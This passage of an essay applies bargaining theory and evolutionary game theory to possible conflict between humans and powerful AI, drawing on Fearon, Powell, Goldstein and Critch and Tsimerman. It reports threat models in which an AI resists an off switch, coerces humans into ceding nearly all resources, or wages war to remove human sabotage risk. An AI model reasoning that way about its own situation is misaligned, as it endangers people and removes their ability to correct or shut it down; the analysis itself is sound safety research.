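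*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more favourable result than any of them. In its model, humans and AI can settle into a stable and mutually beneficial relationship if institutions regulate it. Too little regulation can lead to domination, and too much can hold back development. But the stability depends on each side continuing to supply something the other needs, so the model is more useful for managing a partnership than for predicting whether AI will continue to need one.

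Researchers could measure some of this dependence. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still rely on people for labour, chips and power, alongside the usual tests of their capabilities. A chip plant that needs 2,000 workers gives people some leverage over AI. If the same plant needed only 20, those workers might still have leverage, but almost everyone else would have lost theirs.

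## Does a clash over resources lead to fighting?

An AI that no longer needed people could still have a reason not to fight them, because a war would use up some of the resources it hoped to win. Step 6 of the resource argument, that displacement comes through conflict, therefore needs separate support. Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars between countries.

### Why a deal should beat a war

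Wars destroy lives and resources, and both sides usually know this before they start. If they could agree in advance to roughly the result that fighting would produce, both would avoid these losses. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that to explain a war between rational opponents, we have to identify what stopped them from making such a deal. Showing that one side expected to gain by fighting isn't enough, because it might have gained more from a deal.

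Suppose humans and an AI dispute 100 units of resources. The AI has a 90% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses the equivalent of 5 units by fighting. On average, the AI gets 90 − 5 = 85 units from a war and humans get 10 − 5 = 5. If they agree that humans keep 10 units and the AI gets 90, each side is 5 units better off. Any deal that leaves humans with more than 5 but fewer than 15 units is better for both sides than fighting.

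More generally, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B

The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so there is always room for a deal if fighting costs anything.

Fearon's result assumes that the prize can be divided in any proportion and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. An AI that valued 100 units of a resource far more than twice as much as 50 might prefer to gamble on a fight, while one with steeply diminishing returns would have more reason than usual to settle.

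### Bluffs and wrong guesses

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If humans in the example think the AI's chance is only 70%, they expect 30 − 5 = 25 units from a war and won't settle for less. The AI still wants at least 85. Together they want at least 110 units, but there are only 100. A disagreement like this rules out a deal whenever it exceeds 10 percentage points, because the two sides would lose a total of 10 units by fighting.

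They could try to correct this by comparing what they know, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

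War is also possible when the two sides agree on the odds but one doesn't know how much the other would suffer from fighting. Say the AI makes a single final offer, and fighting would do humans either 5 units of harm or only 1. Humans will accept 5 units if the harm would be 5, but no less than 9 if it would be 1. Offering 9 guarantees peace and leaves the AI with 91. Offering 5 leaves it with 95 if humans accept and 85 if they fight. The lower offer is better for the AI on average if it thinks humans are more than 60% likely to accept, so it might knowingly accept an almost 40% risk of war.

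### Promises the stronger side won't keep

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It is especially serious when one side is quickly becoming stronger.

Suppose 100 units are at stake this year and another 100 next year, a war this year would decide who gets both, and each side would lose 5 units by fighting in either year. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now but will have only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 5 = 135 units to humans and 0.3 × 200 − 5 = 55 to the AI, so both would prefer a deal that gave humans 140 and the AI 60. But humans could get 140 only if the AI gave them at least 40 next year, and it can't credibly promise them more than 15, because it could get 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 by fighting then. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, humans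 would end up with at most 115, which is less than the 135 they can expect from attacking now.

In this example, humans start the war. Fearon points out that a declining side may fight to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect a later attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight when

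Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 10% of the prize, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a third, the fall has to be more than 50 points. A rising side can sometimes prevent such a war by limiting its own growth, and Fearon notes that this may be in its interest while it is still weak.

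A large advantage for whoever strikes first creates a similar problem. If the AI would win 90% of the time by attacking first but only 75% of the time if humans attacked first, it would want at least 85 units to stay peaceful and humans would want at least 20. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot from behind. Expecting to meet again, which often helps people cooperate, doesn't help here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves and thought they mainly make other disputes harder to settle.

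### Prizes that can't be divided

Some disputes seem to have no middle ground. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and two princes can't easily share a throne. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could make war rational in principle, but he thought it was rarely what prevented a settlement, since the sides can usually offer compensation, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate building contracts among their families.

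Powell argues that indivisible prizes don't explain war even in principle. War over such a prize is like a lottery in which both sides lose something by taking part. If humans and the AI instead drew lots at the same odds as war, 90 to 10 in the AI's favor, each would avoid losing 5 units. But the loser has to accept the result, and an AI that lost the draw would still have a 90% chance of winning a war. Powell therefore counts indivisibility as another commitment problem.

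This is convincing, and the distinction matters little for land, water and energy, which are easy to divide. Control over the AI is harder to share, because an off switch that humans can use without the AI's consent either works or doesn't.

### Why humans and AI might fail to agree

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks these problems are especially likely between humans and AI. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. They could fight a war without a government if they coordinated well enough to gather resources and resist human states.

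Nobody has fought a war against AI, so generals can't study how the enemy fought last time, as they can before an ordinary war. An AI's high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a probability of victory. Developers have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, and biological weapons may have no effect on computers. Goldstein recognises that this uncertainty matters only if the two sides are unsure in different ways. They might be, because AI systems may analyse the evidence differently from humans, and people who assume that machines will always be docile may think a human victory is certain.

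Shifts in power are a more serious danger. AI systems have improved as developers gave them more data and computing power, sometimes gaining abilities suddenly, and they might eventually speed up their own development. Some of the likely disputes would also be about power, such as whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off switch, and the outcome would strengthen or weaken the AI in the next negotiation.

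Goldstein's third worry is that a limited war would become a total one. Armies sometimes stop at a shoreline or refrain from using nuclear weapons without a formal agreement, because each side recognises the limit and expects the other to respect it. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does best to show restraint only if it expects the other to do the same. Humans and AI might have trouble finding a limit that protects both, since AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to avoid attacking, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

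Goldstein proposes several remedies:

| Problem | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about who would win | Measure AI's military abilities better, run war games, and build AI systems that analyse evidence as people do |
| Rapid shifts in power | Cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit AI's ability to improve AI |
| No shared limits on war | Separate civilian from military AI systems, give AI a territory such as Antarctica, or publish a list matching each human city to a computing cluster |
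| Too little to lose by fighting | Give AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade |

Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. The proposal relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. That finding comes from human countries, so it is weak evidence about a state whose citizens could add voters by copying themselves.

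The cap on capabilities looks like the best of these ideas because it deals directly with the commitment problem and gives people time to measure what they are facing. An AI territory is riskier. It would create a clear border, but AI with its own power stations and factories would depend less on people and could grow stronger faster.

Better measurement could also make fighting more likely. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. If tests showed that AI would be unbeatable within a year, an undecided government might conclude that it had to attack at once.

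### What the stronger side will accept

In the bargaining model, the two sides avoid war when both know the odds and can keep their promises, but the terms of peace depend on what each would get from a war. The table shows what happens to a dispute over 100 units as an AI becomes more likely to win and loses less by fighting. The first row matches Fearon's example of two people dividing $100.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Cost of war to humans | What humans could get in a deal |
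|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30 to 70 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 to 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 5 | 0 to 0.2 |

The most the AI will leave to humans is a share of the prize equal to their chance of winning plus the AI's losses from the fighting itself, measured as a fraction of the prize. As both approach zero, so does the humans' share. In this model, the devastation a war would cause people doesn't raise that limit and only makes them willing to accept less.

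Starting with most of the resources doesn't protect humans either. If they hold 60 of the 100 units and the AI holds 40, an AI that expects 85 from a war will want to change the division. Powell shows that the weaker side, if it has full information, does better by conceding whatever it takes to prevent the attack. In the last row of the table, humans would have to give up at least 59.8 of their 60 units. Similarly, in Mohseni's model of exchange, an AI that doesn't care about people offers them less as it becomes more independent.

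Whether people could live on 0.2% depends on how much is in dispute. 0.2% of the Sun's total energy output is more than four million times what reaches Earth, but 0.2% of Earth's land is an area about the size of Italy, which would have to support more than eight billion people.

So an AI could displace humans almost completely while remaining at peace with them. If the AI secured the deal by threatening to attack, that would count as coercion, and so as conflict, even if nobody fought. But people who expected to lose a fight might give way before the AI made any threat.

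Fighting could still happen even if the sides were very unequal. In the third row of the table, the AI will leave humans at most 2 units. If humans wrongly believe they have a 10% chance of winning, they will hold out for 5, and the two sides can't agree. As the AI's superiority grows, even slight overconfidence can rule out a deal.

Goldstein doesn't apply the analysis to AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows. People don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, for example. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is too powerful for Goldstein to expect bargaining to matter.

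### Displacement through markets and pollution

People could also lose what they need without an opponent demanding it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways AI might lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans. In four of them, a state, an institution, a small group of individuals or an AI intends to kill, while the fifth happens without anyone intending to kill.

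That scenario begins with AI systems handling business correspondence and robots becoming common assistants. People start to see the robots as friends, and some countries give them legal rights. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost every job better than people. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and human voters become a minority. Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. In some regions, pollution rises to levels that harm people but not robots. Farming ends, and within a few years most of the remaining humans starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

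Rising food prices would make farming profitable again only if hungry people could outbid the machines for land, but in the scenario they have lost their jobs and few still own robots. A government could reserve farmland for food, but people have also lost their majority at elections, so they cannot ensure that it does.

Some people in the scenario protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". This open conflict comes after people have lost most of their political and economic power. Displacement leads to the fighting, which is the reverse of step 6 in the resource argument. Most of the deaths would still happen if nobody protested.

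Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to prevent, not a forecast, and it depends on many political choices that people could refuse to make. But most of the displacement in it, like the exclusion in Gause's tubes, requires no violence, because every sale of farmland could be legal.

### Why animals often avoid serious fights

Animals settle many disputes without formal agreements or serious injury. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and male mule deer push antlers but don't attack an opponent that turns away. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) showed in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that it can also benefit the individual.

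"The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973) simulated contests between animals that could use either safe or dangerous tactics. Winning added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. A "hawk" always used dangerous tactics, while a "retaliator" used them only after an attack. Against a retaliator, another retaliator gained an average of 29 points per contest, but a hawk lost 18. A population of retaliators would therefore remain stable, because hawks would do worse than everyone else.

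Restraint succeeds in this model largely because a loser can retreat and compete again later. Maynard Smith and Price noted that all-out fighting would win if each animal had only one decisive battle in its life, making retreat as bad as injury, or if a single dangerous move injured the opponent 90% of the time. A struggle over control of Earth could resemble either case, since there may be only one chance to win and whoever moves first may have a large advantage.

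The contestants in the model were also equally good at fighting. In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a biologist recalls watching male dung flies fight over females and noticing that the opponents usually differed in some obvious way, such as size or which one already had the female. He thought models had to include these differences.

The effect of unequal strength is easiest to see in a simpler model, the hawk-dove game. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. If one fights and the other retreats, the fighter gets the prize. If neither fights, each gets half on average. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury of size C. When C is larger than V, the stable outcome is for each animal to choose to fight with probability V/C. For a prize of 10 and an injury of 40, each chooses to fight a quarter of the time, and both fight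 in one meeting out of 16.

*Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* replaces the even odds with a chance of winning that depends on the difference in strength. If the stronger animal wins 90% of the time, a fight is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 to it and 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 40 = −35 to the weaker one. The stronger animal should then always be willing to fight and the weaker one should always retreat, so they never fight and the stronger one takes the whole resource.

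Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply the hawk-dove game to humans and AI and report that it predicts a balance between aggressive and peaceful strategies. This hopeful result depends on both sides having roughly even odds of winning a fight, which people worried about superintelligence don't expect.

In other contests, whoever holds out longer wins. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed this "war of attrition", in which both sides lose more the longer they continue. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival could always wait slightly longer or give up at once, so contestants should vary how long they persist. They can avoid the wait by following a rule such as "the later arrival retreats". This rule can last even if arriving first makes an animal no more likely to outlast its rival.

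Property law works in a similar way, and humans were here first. But in Maynard Smith's model, the first arrival has to be willing to keep waiting even after its losses exceed the value of the prize, and both sides lose equally by waiting. A stored AI could wait while losing almost nothing, whereas people would soon run out of food.

### Would a powerful AI avoid people?

Some people expect a powerful AI to keep away from humans instead of fighting them. Jellyfish can hurt swimmers, but swimmers usually move to another part of the beach rather than try to exterminate them. Rival companies and criminal gangs likewise often look for new markets. On this view, greater ability doesn't make an AI more likely to destroy people, because although it makes destroying them easier, it also makes it easier to find energy elsewhere.

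The war of attrition supports the point about ability. Maynard Smith measures the value of winning a territory by how much better that territory is than the next-best one available. An AI that could do nearly as well in a desert or in orbit would gain little by fighting over a wheat field.

The comparison with other species is less reassuring. Most species have little to do with one another, so their peaceful relations are weak evidence about how two parties that want the same land would behave. When people wanted land that wild mammals were using, the mammals usually lost it. An AI that ignored people might also endanger them, as in MIRI's scenario of an overheated planet.

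Avoiding people might also leave an AI with a permanent security problem. Powell describes how a country may choose war because defending itself forever would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. If guarding against human sabotage used 1 unit of an AI's resources a year, while a war would use 20 units and end the danger, an AI that expected to last for centuries and gave equal weight to every year would prefer war. This would be true even if it had no use for anything people owned. The people it was avoiding could also build a rival superintelligence, which MIRI lists as a separate danger from competition for resources.

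It is least practical for humans and AI to avoid each other while AI still runs on Earth's power grids, in buildings near human cities. People could lose their farmland before most AI activity moved into space.
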